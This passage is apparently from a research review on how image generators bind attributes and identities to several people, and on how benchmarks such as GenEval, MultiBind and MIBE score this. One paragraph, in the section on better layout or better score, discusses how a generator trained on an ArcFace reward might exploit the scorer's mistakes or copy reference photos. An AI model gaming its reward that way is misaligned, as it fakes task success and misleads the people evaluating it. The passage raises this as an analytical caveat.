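| Reward for different faces within a picture | 66.2% | 78.6% | 50.8% |
| Plus reward for different faces across pictures | 67.3% | 80.2% | 72.5% |
| Plus reward for the right count | 81.1% | 83.2% | 68.3% |
| Plus reward for quality | 79.2% | 82.6% | 73.7% |
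| Plus smaller groups first | 83.5% | 89.7% | 90.6% |

The first reward made the faces within each picture differ from each other, but the same faces reappeared in other pictures, so the last column hardly changed. The count reward brought back the missing people, but some pictures then had faces lined up in an unnatural grid. The researchers added the quality reward to discourage this.

Duplicate faces differ slightly from misbinding, in which an attribute goes to the wrong person, because a request like "Five people in a sidewalk cafe" doesn't give anyone a particular face. The evidence that DISCO helps is much weaker for attributes that a request does assign. On GenEval2, a general benchmark of combined instructions, Flux-Dev's attribute score was 67.2 before DISCO training and 66.9 after it, while its counting score rose from 53.9 to 58.7 and its score for actions from 19.0 to 27.2. Borse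 and colleagues show example pictures in which each person has the requested clothes and hairstyle, but they don't report how often this succeeds. A generator can evidently learn to draw five different people without getting better at giving each one the right attributes.

### Training on halfway scenes

Image generators sometimes draw the familiar version of a scene instead of the one requested. *Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (Malakouti and Kovashka, 2025) reports that leading generators, when asked for requests such as "mouse chasing cat", consistently drew the cat chasing the mouse. Yet they could draw intermediate scenes, such as a mouse chasing a boy, which puts the mouse in its unusual active role, or a girl chasing a cat, which puts the cat in its unusual passive one. The paper's repair, ReBind, uses a language model to write requests for such scenes, then trains the generator on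 the scenes without changing its architecture.

If a generator can draw the halfway scenes before any training, such as a mouse that chases and a cat that someone chases, it can depict each animal in the requested role. It fails when the reversed scene is much more common, which fits the explanation that familiar combinations override the request. Malakouti and Kovashka tested who does what to whom, mostly with animals. Putting a grandmother's leather jacket on the young man beside her may be a similar error, but they didn't test clothing.

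### Better layout, better binding or a better score

MH-OmniGen gives the most direct evidence that attention is a cause, because its weights didn't change. Reinforcement learning can't locate a fault as precisely, since it adjusts weights in many parts of the model at once. But the success of DISCO and Ar2Can counts against the idea that the architecture makes these failures unavoidable. Flux-Dev could draw seven different faces after 13 hours of training. Borse and colleagues suggest in *Ar2Can* that Flux-Kontext merged and swapped faces because it had learned mainly from pictures of one subject. Their results fit that explanation, but they didn't test it by changing the original training data. None of these experiments changed the text encoder alone, so they don't show how much it contributes.

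Average facial similarity can also rise because the layout improves, even if binding does not. Suppose a generator leaves out one of four people and draws the other three with a similarity of 60. The missing person counts as zero, so the average is 45. If a planner restores the fourth person at the same similarity, the average rises to 60, although the other three faces are no more accurate and no attribute has moved to the right person.

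Missing people may explain part of the difference between Ar2Can and OmniGen in larger groups. Ar2Can's similarity was 67.7 for two people and 69.5 for five, while OmniGen's fell from 60.8 to 35.2 as its count accuracy fell sharply. WithAnyone, a rival drawing model that used one of Ar2Can's planners, also stayed nearly level, at 45.7 and 42.7. But missing people can't explain every decline. XVerse, which had no planned layout, drew the right number in 96.9% of pictures of two people and 90.1% of pictures of four, yet its similarity to the references fell from 39.6 to 24.6.

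By the same reasoning, MH-OmniGen's gains for two and three people probably reflect better faces, since its counts there were already close to 90% and hardly changed. Restoring missing people also can't fully explain Ar2Can's gain from training, whether that gain is 54 points or 29, because the count improved by only about six percentage points. But better faces don't necessarily mean better binding, because the score would rise in the same way whether a face stopped drifting or stopped taking features from its neighbour. To distinguish these two improvements, researchers would have to compare each generated face with the other people's references, as Tian and colleagues do.

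Scores from face-recognition software are also harder to trust when the same software supplies the training reward, because training can exploit the software's mistakes. DISCO's training and main tests both used RetinaFace to detect faces and ArcFace to compare them. Ar2Can's reward and similarity score also relied on ArcFace. A generator might learn to make small changes that cause ArcFace to classify two faces as different people, or it might copy the reference photograph when the user wanted the same person in a new pose.

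When Borse and colleagues rewarded Ar2Can only for facial similarity, its similarity score reached 84.9, compared with 65.9 for their chosen mix of rewards at the same stage. But the share of pictures with the right number of people fell to 72.7%, the quality score fell from 29.2 to 25.6, and they say the pictures looked poor. An earlier form of the reward, which compared faces at the exact planned positions, produced pasted-looking faces of unnatural sizes. On a separate test set, the finished system's facial similarity score was 54.3 against the supplied photographs and 36.5 against other photographs of the same people. Some drop is normal because two photographs of one person never match perfectly, but copying the supplied photographs would widen it.

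Human judgments partly support these results. For DISCO, 25 people compared 22 pairs of pictures, one made by Flux-Dev before training and one after, and chose the one with less similar faces. Their collective choices agreed perfectly with the duplicate measure, so people can see the differences that ArcFace measures. The judges weren't asked whether the pictures followed the request. For Ar2Can, 25 people compared its pictures of three to five people with those from two rivals, DreamO and XVerse, and preferred Ar2Can's for 88% of the requests. They didn't see pictures from Flux-Kontext before training, so their votes can't confirm how much the training improved it.

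## What general composition benchmarks measure

Composition benchmarks such as GenEval 2 give a generator hundreds or thousands of requests that combine objects, attributes, numbers and positions, then check how much of each request appears in the picture. Most of these benchmarks use objects rather than people. DISCO training left Flux-Dev's attribute score on GenEval 2 almost unchanged.

### From a request to a score

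A generator asked for "a red book and a yellow vase" might draw a yellow book beside a red vase. A program has to catch this swap, which it can do using object detection or questions about the image.

*GenEval* (2023) uses a detection model to outline the book and the vase. It then cuts out each object, hides the background, and uses CLIP to pick the colour name that fits best. CLIP picks "yellow" for the book and "red" for the vase, so the picture scores 0. A picture with a red book and no vase would also score 0.

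TIFA, a question-answering method from the same year, uses a language model to turn the request into questions such as "Is there a book?" and "Is the book red?". A vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, answers them, and the score is the share of right answers. If there is one question for each object and each colour, the swapped picture and the picture with no vase both get two out of four, so the score can't be used to distinguish a swap from an omission.

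*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. A detector finds each object, and a vision-language model answers an open question about the cropped object, such as "What color is the book?", which doesn't reveal the expected answer. A language model then compares the answer with the request and gives partial credit, so turquoise instead of blue scores between 0.5 and 1. The swapped picture would score close to 0, and the one with no vase about 0.5.

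### The first benchmarks

GenEval and T2I-CompBench, both from 2023, made this kind of testing standard. GenEval has 553 requests in six categories: one object, two objects, counting, colour, position and "color attribution", which covers requests like the one for the book and the vase. The expanded T2I-CompBench++ tests eight aspects, including whether each object has the right colour, texture and shape.

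Newer models score much higher on these benchmarks than early ones did. On GenEval, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew both requested objects 51% of the time but scored only 17% for colour attribution, according to figures collected in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026). SDXL scored 74% and 23%. In the comparison by Shahabadi and colleagues, the larger Infinity model, from 2025, scored 76.5% for colour attribution. On T2I-CompBench++, which uses a different scale, it scored 0.827 for colour and SDXL scored 0.593.

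### When the judge falls behind

An automatic judge can become less accurate as generators change, even if the test stays the same. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this benchmark drift in *GenEval 2*. When GenEval came out, its verdicts matched people's on 83% of pictures. To check whether that still held, the researchers collected more than 23,000 human judgments on pictures from eight generators.

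GenEval gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 44.8, close to the human score of 42.5. But it gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the first Nano Banana, only 75.4, compared with a human score of 93.1, so most of that model's apparent failures were GenEval's mistakes. One weakness is that GenEval works out positions from the objects' outlines. It would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the outlines overlap so much.

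*EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling generators, reports a similar problem. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 of the method's pictures that GenEval had failed and accepted 190 of them. This check covered only the failures, so it couldn't find pictures that GenEval had wrongly passed.

A drifting judge also gives higher scores to pictures that are easy for it to interpret. *Lens* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to rewrite GenEval's requests so that the generator draws them "in a way that GenEval can verify". This is a sensible way to get a fair score from a poor judge, but the score is a weaker guide to how the generator performs when an ordinary user types the original words.

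Drift also makes a falling score hard to interpret. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) lists GenEval scores of 0.87 for the original Qwen-Image and 0.75 for a later version, Qwen-Image 2512. On Qwen-Image-Bench, a newer and broader test, the later version leads by 51.3 to 48.5. It may have become worse at counting and placing objects, where it lost the most points on GenEval, or GenEval's old detector may make more errors on its pictures.

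### Adding more constraints

GenEval 2 has 800 new requests, each with three to ten elements, which Kamath and colleagues call atoms. An atom is an object, an attribute, a relation or a number above one, so the request for the book and the vase has four. People judged pictures that the same eight generators made for half of these requests. Qwen-Image did best when given requests that a language model had expanded. It got 85.3% of atoms right, but only 35.8% of its pictures were right in every respect.

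This gap could arise even if the atoms didn't interfere with each other. Given the benchmark's equal mix of request lengths, if each atom independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of pictures would be entirely right, which is close to the actual figure. But interference may already have lowered the 85.3%, because GenEval 2 doesn't test each atom alone.

Even the four best generators averaged close to zero at the highest levels of complexity. Besides being longer, these requests contain harder elements. The template allows at most three kinds of object, so a request can reach ten atoms only by including numbers and relations, which the generators handled less well than objects and attributes. Kamath and colleagues also report that many attribute errors arose when a request gave different attributes to different objects.

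Soft-TIFA scores new generators without human judges. It puts one question per atom to a judge model and uses the model's confidence in the right answer. If the confidence is 0.95 for the book, its red colour and the vase, but 0.10 for the vase's yellow colour, the ordinary average is 0.74, which hides the error fairly well. The geometric mean (multiply the four numbers and take the fourth root) is 0.54. Given one picture that people accepted and one they rejected, the geometric mean ranks the accepted one higher 94.5% of the time. It isn't a success rate, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6, while people accepted 31.0% of its pictures.

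*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested five open generators on 27 failure modes, with 25 to 30 difficult requests for each. People labelled every picture for one failure mode. Four of the generators gave objects the right colours in at least 93% of pictures, while SDXL did so in 40%. Shapes were harder, with success rates from 3% to 60%, and none of the generators passed a single counting request. In a separate test, Flux-Dev's success rate fell from 65.5% with one object to 10.3% with two and 3.4% with three. The fall is clear, but the exact rates are uncertain because these percentages correspond to only 19, 3 and 1 successes out of 29.

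SANEval is much larger, with about 5,000 simple requests made from templates and 250 written by people, some of which describe dense scenes or use metaphors. All six generators did worse on the requests written by people. For example, GPT-Image-1's colour score fell from 0.59 to 0.31, and Seedream 3.0's from 0.63 to 0.57. SANEval's scores correlated only weakly with human ratings of individual pictures, at 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation fell to 0.10 when Pramanik and colleagues stopped rounding the average human rating. For GenEval and T2I-CompBench++, it was about zero on the same pictures.

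### Several objects of the same kind

Two people are harder to tell apart than a book and a vase because they belong to the same category. *M3T2IBench* (Zhang and Wan, 2025) tests the equivalent problem with objects. Its 10,000 requests contain up to five objects, often several of one kind, such as three benches in different colours.

Questions don't work well here. A model that sees two bowls can't answer "Is the first bowl brown?", because nothing in the picture makes one of them the first. M3T2IBench instead detects the objects, tries every way of pairing them with the descriptions, and keeps the pairing that makes the most colours and positions correct. It then combines this accuracy with the counting error, which is the number of missing or extra objects:

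AlignScore = ½ × (accuracy + 1 / (counting error + 1))

A picture with every colour and position right but one object too many scores ½ × (1 + ½) = 0.75. Flux-Dev had the highest average score of the unmodified generators, 0.548. It got 65.7% of colours and positions right and was off by an average of 1.27 objects per picture.

Zhang and Wan also compared requests with four objects in total. Accuracy usually fell as more of the four belonged to the same category. The scoring may understate this effect, because the program can pair objects of the same kind with the descriptions in more ways and is more likely to find one that scores well. In some pictures, two bowls that should have had different colours both came out brown and white, and two clocks merged into one clock with both colours.

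This kind of pairing can miss a swap. If the request is for one red book and one yellow book, exchanging the colours gives an equally correct picture. A swap is an error only if each object has a second property, such as a position, and people usually have several such properties. If a user asks for an elderly woman in a red coat and a young woman in a blue one, exchanging the coats makes the picture wrong, and a test would have to check age and coat colour together to detect the error.

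### Scores for current generators

GenEval no longer separates the leading models. Of the 23 generators listed in *LLaDA-Image*, 15 score between 0.82 and 0.89. DPG-Bench, which uses long descriptions, has the same problem, with 22 of 24 generators scoring between 83.6 and 88.6 out of 100. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), another developer's report, notes a significant gap between scores on both tests and human preferences, and includes its own results for reference only.

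Small differences in score can also be noise. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), scores based on one picture per request varied by about 1.3 points for one generator and 2.4 for another. Averaging four pictures per request halved this variation. Kamath and colleagues note that papers usually report gains of two or three points on GenEval.

Scores on question-answering tests can also reach a ceiling. In *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), five generators scored between 92.0 and 98.5 on a test similar to TIFA, and 84% of the pictures got full marks. This test checked only whether things were present, so a picture could pass with something in the wrong role. GPT-Image-2 came first on it but fourth on a second test, which checked whether the generator had drawn a figure of speech literally.

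Newer tests still show differences between these models. In the table, the GenEval scores come from *Mage-Flow* (2026), the Qwen-Image-Bench scores for following the request come from *LLaDA-Image*, and the *GenOlympiad* results come from Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026). GenOlympiad is a set of 801 deliberately difficult requests, and its strict score is the percentage of scored requests for which the picture meets every requirement.

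| Generator | GenEval | Qwen-Image-Bench, following the request | GenOlympiad, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.84 | 55.4 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | – | 61.4 | 6.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | – | 65.8 | 10.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | – | – | 14.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.83 | 60.3 | 23.9 |
| Seedream 4.5 | – | 57.4 | 3.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | – | – | 15.1 |

GPT-Image-1 and Nano Banana Pro are level on GenEval but far apart on GenOlympiad. The two newer tests rank GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro in opposite orders because they measure different things. GenOlympiad includes requests such as 23 dice that add up to 131, so a low score isn't evidence of misbinding. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote the requests first, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, so much of the image model's difficulty must have been in working out what to draw.

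The part of GenOlympiad closest to pictures of people tests consistency across an image, such as whether a comic character keeps the same hat, clothes and rings from panel to panel. Nano Banana Pro met every requirement in 24.4% of these tasks and GPT-Image-2.5 in 9.8%. But Hu and colleagues don't report how often one character's clothes ended up on another.

### How far the results apply to people

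High colour scores show that current generators can usually keep two colours on two different objects. They are less likely than generators from 2022 to make a gross error, such as drawing a red dog beside a green coat when the user asked for a green dog beside a red coat. The M3T2IBench results are more relevant to pictures of two people, and they are worse. But they come from tests of generators released by 2024 on objects such as benches and bowls, so they support a prediction about people without testing it directly.

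Clothing also has to be matched to its wearer. "A red book" only requires the generator to give the book the right colour, while "a woman in a red coat" requires it to make the coat red and put it on the woman. A generator can draw a red coat on the wrong person, and a test that only finds the coat and checks its colour would pass the picture.

Asking about the person instead can make one error look like another. If a generator swaps the coats of an elderly woman and a younger one, the answer to "Is the woman in the red coat elderly?" becomes no, and the test records an error in age when only the coats are wrong. Zhang and Wan describe the same problem with objects. A question about where "black A" is can fail because A has the wrong colour, even if it is in the right place. SANEval may have a related weakness, since its program groups attributes under the object's name and can lose the information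 about which of several chairs should be green. Two people both listed as "woman" could cause the same problem.

None of these benchmarks has a category for gender, age or build. M3T2IBench assigns only colours, SANEval adds shapes and textures, and GenEval 2 uses colours, materials and patterns. FineGRAIN includes people, with categories for actions, anatomy, emotion and social relations. Flux-Dev succeeded in 85% of the pictures testing social relations and 77% of those testing emotion, but these results don't show whether each person received the right attributes. Hayes and colleagues also found that vision-language models often overlooked distorted bodies, so an automatic judge may be least reliable on the features a test of people needs to check.

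Benchmarks favour colour partly for practical reasons. Zhang and Wan chose it to reduce ambiguity, and two judges will agree more readily that a bench is red than that a man is stocky or a woman looks 60. In SANEval, all six generators scored lower on shape than on colour, with GPT-Image-1 scoring 0.30 on shape and 0.59 on colour. If generators handle build more like shape than colour, colour scores will overstate how well they handle build.

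## What benchmarks of several people in one picture have found

Four benchmarks test generators on groups of people rather than objects. MultiHuman-Testbench counts the faces and compares them with the reference images. MultiBind measures whether one person's features have moved to another. In MIBE, people judge the pictures. *When Identities Collapse* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which preceded MIBE and shares four of its authors, tests generators with up to ten subjects.

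In benchmarks that compared group sizes, generators usually did worse with more people. The best generators' scores depend heavily on what counts as success. In MultiBind, Nano Banana Pro got 84.0% of faces right, while in MIBE, GPT-Image-1.5 got 28.1% of pictures right.

### Counting the people

For MultiHuman-Testbench, Borse and colleagues wrote 100 requests in which everyone does the same thing, each with versions for one to five people, and 25 in which people do different things, each with versions for two to five. They combined each of these 600 versions with three sets of reference faces, making 1,800 test cases with 5,550 different faces in total. The versions of a request differ mainly in the number of people, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the effect of group size.

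The benchmark covered about 30 generators. The table shows four that worked from reference faces without help with the layout. GPT-Image-1 is OpenAI's generator from 2025, and the other three are open systems from 2023 and 2024. In each cell, the first number is the share of pictures with the right number of faces, and the second is the average facial similarity to the references, where 100 is a perfect match.

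| Generator | Two people | Three people | Four people | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 90.7% / 31.8 | 91.8% / 29.5 | 89.5% / 27.8 | 75.3% / 24.9 |
| OmniGen | 88.8% / 60.8 | 88.0% / 52.3 | 23.2% / 42.2 | 21.6% / 35.2 |
| UniPortrait | 90.6% / 56.5 | 76.3% / 46.4 | 23.7% / 33.8 | 14.1% / 28.6 |
| FastComposer | 62.9% / 15.3 | 11.2% / 7.4 | 3.2% / 7.2 | 1.1% / 5.9 |

OmniGen draws the right number of people about as reliably for three as for two, but when asked for four, it gets the number right in only 23% of pictures. If it made errors independently for each person, at the rate implied by its three-person pictures, it would get about 84% right. GPT-Image-1 has a smaller drop between four people and five. Vatsa and colleagues suggested that training pictures seldom show larger groups, which could explain both drops, but nobody tested that here.

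Models also often drew the wrong number of people when given only a text prompt, without reference faces. Flux-Dev drew the right number in 66.9% of three-person pictures and 46.4% of five-person ones, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 fell from 61.0% to 28.8%. OmniGen scored 64.0% for three people without reference faces and 88.0% with them, so the faces may have served as a cue for how many people to draw. They didn't help with four people, where OmniGen scored 29.0% without them and 23.2% with them.

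Drawing the right number of people is largely a separate skill from making them look right. In another test, Borse and colleagues gave some generators a picture showing the pose each person should take. With this picture, MIP-Adapter, a system for combining several references, drew the right number of people in 81.5% of pictures, up from 39.2%, but its facial similarity rose only from 11.9 to 14.1.

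The benchmark also tests actions, but this test can't detect most misbinding. One request has five carol singers, two of them holding song books, and a language model checks whether two people in the picture hold song books, no matter which two. GPT-Image-1 scored 91.1 out of 100 on requests like this, and OmniGen scored 71.3.

### Likeness in larger groups

Facial similarity fell with group size for every generator in the table. Part of this decline comes from missing people, because each missing person scores zero. GPT-Image-1 gives the clearest comparison because it drew the right number of people about 90% of the time in groups of two, three and four. Its rate of missing people therefore hardly changed, yet its similarity still fell from 31.8 to 27.8.

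For OmniGen, we can make a rough correction. Assume that every picture with the wrong number of people lacks exactly one, and that the remaining faces are as accurate as in the other pictures. A four-person picture with someone missing can then reach only three quarters of the normal score. Since 76.8% of OmniGen's four-person pictures had the wrong number, its average would be

0.232 + 0.768 × 0.75 ≈ 0.81

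of what it would be with everyone present. Dividing 42.2 by 0.81 gives about 52. The same correction gives 64 for two people, 54 for three and 42 for five. Individual faces therefore seem to get less accurate in larger groups, but most of the drop between three and four people could be due to omission. These figures would change if many pictures had an extra person or lacked more than one. Even a real decline in likeness doesn't have to be misbinding, since smaller faces can also drift.

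*When Identities Collapse* reports much larger declines. Chen and colleagues tested three open generators, MOSAIC, XVerse and PSR, on 75 requests for two, four, six, eight or ten people and animals. In a third of the requests the subjects stand apart, in a third one partly hides another, and in the rest they touch, for example by hugging. Each generator drew three pictures per request. The researchers measured likeness with DINOv2, a model that converts a picture into a list of numbers and is sensitive to fine detail.

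MOSAIC did best with two subjects, but its average similarity to the references fell from 0.425 with two to 0.235 with four and 0.110 with ten. A subject counts as "collapsed" if its similarity is below 0.4. In MOSAIC's pictures, 48.9% of subjects collapsed when there were two and 96.0% when there were ten. With ten subjects, the rate was 96.4% for XVerse and 97.8% for PSR.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of group size. The researchers compared each reference with the whole generated picture rather than with the matching person in it, and even a perfect group photograph of ten people doesn't look much like a portrait of any one of them. They chose this method because overlapping people are hard to outline accurately.

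A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Represent each of N subjects by a vector of length 1, and assume that the subjects have nothing in common, so that their vectors are at right angles. If the picture's vector is the average of these, its similarity to each reference is

similarity = 1/√N

The value of 1/√N is 0.71 for two subjects, 0.41 for six, 0.35 for eight and 0.32 for ten. With a threshold of 0.4, every subject in a perfect picture of eight or ten people would therefore count as collapsed, but none would in groups of up to six. The formula doesn't give the size of the correction, because DINOv2 doesn't simply average the subjects and two portraits always have something in common. MOSAIC's similarity fell faster than 1/√N, so part of the decline may be real. Scoring real group photographs in the same way would have shown how much of the fall comes from the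 measure.

The collapse rate also fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' statement that current models excel with two to four subjects in simple layouts. Across the paper's three kinds of scene, 81.7% of MOSAIC's subjects collapsed in groups of four.

The paper's observations of individual pictures are more informative about binding. When people touched, clothing colours, glasses and facial features passed from one person to another. In groups of eight to ten, a generator often drew several copies of one reference and ignored the others. When one person partly hid another, some pictures had fused limbs or floating heads. The paper doesn't report how often each error happened.

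### Measuring who took features from whom

MultiBind compares each generated person with every real person in a photograph. Tian and colleagues started with 508 photographs of 1,527 people, with two people in 118 of the photographs, three in 269 and four in 121. Nano Banana Pro, Google's generator from late 2025, redrew each person standing upright with a standard expression. It also filled in the background where the people had been, and human annotators checked the results. The generator being tested receives the redrawn people, the empty background and a detailed description, and has to recreate the original photograph.

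A program then finds the people in the new picture and normally pairs them with the real ones from left to right. It compares their faces, general appearance (such as clothes and hair), poses and expressions. For each of these, it builds a difference matrix with a row for each generated person and a column for each real one. Each entry is a similarity in the new picture minus the corresponding similarity in the photograph.

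For example, two women in a photograph, Anna and Beth, have faces with a similarity of 0.30. In the new picture, Anna's face scores 0.70 against her real face and 0.55 against Beth's. Beth's face scores 0.80 against her real face and 0.32 against Anna's.

| Generated person | Compared with the real Anna | Compared with the real Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.70 − 1.00 = −0.30 | 0.55 − 0.30 = +0.25 |
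| Beth | 0.32 − 0.30 = +0.02 | 0.80 − 1.00 = −0.20 |

Anna's self-retention is −0.30, so she has lost some of her own likeness. Her confusion with Beth is +0.25, so she also looks more like Beth. Beth has lost a little of her likeness without becoming noticeably more like Anna. The two women's similarity to themselves would average 0.75, and nobody could tell from that average that Anna now looks partly like Beth.

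Tian and colleagues turned the differences into verdicts using the cut-offs that best matched human labels. A face counts as keeping its identity if its self-retention is at least −0.91, and as confused if its difference for someone else is at least +0.11. Anna meets both conditions, so the picture counts as blended. Beth meets only the first, so hers is a success.

The first cut-off is very lenient. Everyone has a similarity of 1.00 to themselves, so a generated face passes with a similarity of only 0.09 to the real one. The average was 0.34 for Nano Banana Pro and 0.08 for HunyuanImage 3.0. Part of the loss comes from the test itself, because the generators were given redrawn versions of the faces instead of the real ones. Many of the photographs are also small, with a typical longer side of 500 pixels. Still, a face "success" in MultiBind means only that some likeness survived and that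 the face didn't become much more like anyone else's.

The table shows the percentage of people who passed each measure. The last column shows the percentage of pictures that contained a blended face. The first three generators are commercial systems from late 2025, and the others are open models.

| Generator | Face | Appearance | Pose | Expression | Pictures with a blended face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
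| Nano Banana Pro | 84.0 | 95.4 | 68.0 | 95.3 | 25.3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 82.3 | 94.5 | 60.7 | 93.4 | 24.4 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 58.6 | 91.8 | 60.7 | 93.9 | 53.7 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 38.7 | 78.0 | 59.1 | 87.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 43.7 | 48.4 | 40.4 | 68.1 | 31.5 |
| OmniGen2 | 41.9 | 57.5 | 52.7 | 66.9 | 26.5 |

The commercial systems are good at keeping clothes and hair on the right person, but less good at keeping faces apart. Even the two best blended a face in about a quarter of their pictures. Seedream 4.5 did so in more than half, although it had nearly the same success with appearance. (Most of the researchers work at ByteDance, which makes Seedream, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.)

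The open models made different errors. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 swapped people's appearances in 22.9% of pictures and OmniGen2 did so in 18.9%, compared with 2.0% for Nano Banana Pro. OmniGen2 also blended expressions in half its pictures, so that one person's smile, for example, affected someone else's face. All six generators had difficulty with poses. Tian and colleagues suggest this is because the text describes a pose only partly, and because the pose measure is sensitive to distance and cropping.

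The swap rates may include some errors in which no two people exchanged faces. If Anna came out looking like Beth, and Beth came out looking like nobody in particular, the published formula would count a swap, because neither generated face matches more than one real person. This matters most for generators that often lose a person's likeness altogether. HunyuanImage 3.0 had face swaps in 11.6% of pictures by this formula, but 56.3% of its faces didn't match the people they were meant to show.

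At a success rate of 84.0% per face, Nano Banana Pro would get every face right in about 59% (0.84³) of pictures of three people. This assumes that errors are independent and that the rate is the same for every group size. We can't check the second assumption because MultiBind has no separate results for two, three and four people. The first is probably wrong, because a difficult photograph can affect everyone in it. If errors cluster in the same pictures, more of the others are fully correct, and the real share would be above 59%.

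The success rates cover only people whom the program could match in the pictures from all six generators. It failed to match about a fifth of the people in OmniGen2's pictures, so those people were left out of every generator's score. If they were often small or partly hidden in the original photographs, the remaining people were easier to draw than average, which would make the success rates too high.

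Using Nano Banana Pro to make the references could also have given it an unfair advantage. Tian and colleagues checked this on a smaller set, with new references made by GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream 4.5. Nano Banana Pro's face success fell from 85.6% with its own references to 76.2% and 80.9% with the new ones, but it still had the highest or second-highest score. GPT-Image-1.5 did worse with its own references than with Nano Banana Pro's, which suggests that models don't generally do better with references they made themselves. Seedream's blending problem varied more with the source of the references, affecting 51.3% of pictures with Nano Banana Pro's, 36.7% with GPT-Image-1.5's and 40.5% with its own.

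### What human judges accept

For MIBE, Chen and colleagues used GPT-Image-1 to make 80 reference images, 30 of people and 50 of animals, food and objects. Six generators then combined two, four, six or eight of these subjects in scenes set in a plain white studio. An eight-subject scene may contain only four people, for example a woman lifting a suitcase, another holding a basketball, and two men feeding a parrot and a koala.

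Two people judged each picture without knowing which generator had made it or what the other judge had decided. They checked whether every subject was present, whether everyone looked like their reference, and whether everyone was doing the right thing. The standards were strict enough that a picture failed on appearance if a man had the right face and shirt but the wrong trousers.

GPT-Image-1.5 did best, with 28.1% of pictures meeting all three criteria according to both judges. Seedream 4.5 followed with 23.2%, and the first Nano Banana had 19.0%. Among the open models, a small version of Flux.2 reached 4.6%, while GLM-Image and MOSAIC stayed below 1%. Nano Banana and MOSAIC were tested on a different set of requests from the other four, so small differences in the ranking don't mean much.

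These rates depend a lot on how one combines the two judges' answers. If one judge's approval is enough for each criterion, GPT-Image-1.5's rate rises from 28.1% to 61.2% and Seedream's from 23.2% to 49.2%. The judges agreed well on whether everyone was present, with a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed less on appearance (0.56) and on actions and positions (0.47). People can reasonably disagree about whether a face is close enough to its reference, and averaging their answers doesn't settle the question. The judges also wrote the paper, so they knew which kinds of failure the project was meant to find, though not which generator they were judging.

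Of the three criteria, four generators did worst on appearance, while GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream 4.5 did worst on actions and positions. When a request gave one person two things to do, Nano Banana sometimes drew that person twice, once for each action, and sometimes left out one of the actions.

The synthetic references may have made the task easier. Chen and colleagues tried 22 new subjects, with both synthetic references and real photographs. Judges accepted the appearance of Nano Banana's subjects in 47.2% of pictures made from synthetic references but 30.6% of those made from photographs. Everyone was present in about 89% of pictures with either kind of reference. Users who upload photographs of friends may therefore get worse likenesses than the main results suggest.

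MIBE doesn't isolate the effect of group size, because its larger scenes also have more relations to get right and more people who look alike. Chen and colleagues dressed many of the people in grey T-shirts and jeans to stop generators from relying on clothes to tell them apart. Two people in grey T-shirts appear together in 2.6% of two-subject scenes and 34.4% of eight-subject ones. The share with two people from the same age band rises from 10.8% to 76.3%.

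Real groups are also more likely to include look-alikes as they get bigger, so this difficulty is realistic. But a generator could do worse on larger groups because it confuses similar people, even if the number of people itself had no effect. The judges noticed more missing people and more confused identities in larger scenes, particularly among people with similar clothes or features. The paper reports this as an observation and doesn't give success rates for each group size.

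### How a similarity score can reward an error

MIBE includes a six-person picture from Seedream 4.5 in which a man in a black suit is missing, but his black tie and formal shirt appear on another man, who should be wearing a bomber jacket. A person sees two errors, an omission and a misbinding, but a similarity score may be higher with both errors than with the omission alone.

Many such scores compare each reference with the whole picture. The missing man's reference shows his face, a black suit, a shirt and a tie. If the shirt and tie appear anywhere in the picture, even on someone else, the picture's similarity to his reference can rise.

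In an example with invented numbers, a picture that leaves out the suited man entirely scores 0.20 against his reference and 0.40 against the reference for the other man, who is drawn correctly. The average is 0.30. If the other man is instead drawn in the missing man's shirt and tie, the first score rises to 0.30 and the second falls to 0.36. The average rises to 0.33, even though the picture now has an additional error.

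Whole-picture scores in Tian and colleagues' study were also a poor guide to faces. GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream 4.5 had the same average similarity to the original photographs on one common measure, DINO (0.77), and Seedream scored slightly higher on another, CLIP (0.85 against 0.84). Yet 82.3% of GPT-Image-1.5's faces passed MultiBind's test, compared with 58.6% of Seedream's.

Scores that compare a picture with the text can miss the problem too. In *When Identities Collapse*, PSR's CLIP score for matching the request rose from 0.274 with two subjects to 0.309 with ten, while its pictures became less similar to the reference images. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that generators fall back on a generic group of people when they can't reproduce everyone. That may be true, but the requests for two and ten subjects differed, and CLIP may give higher scores to the longer ones. Either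 way, a good match with the text isn't evidence that the right people are in the picture.

For MIBE, Chen and colleagues tested how often twelve automatic measures picked the same picture as a human judge. Guessing would match the judge 50% of the time. On four of the generators, the best measure, DINO, matched 63.6% of the time, and HPS v2.1, which predicts which pictures people like, matched 52.0% of the time. MultiHuman-Testbench takes its quality score from the same family of models as HPS v2.1, so that score is probably a poor measure of binding. The collapse rate from *When Identities Collapse* was also one of the twelve measures, so it matched human choices no more often than DINO did.

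Face recognition did much better. ArcFace, the software behind MultiHuman-Testbench's similarity score, agreed with human judges in 87.2% of comparisons that involved people, compared with 85.7% for the evaluator that Chen and colleagues had trained for the purpose.

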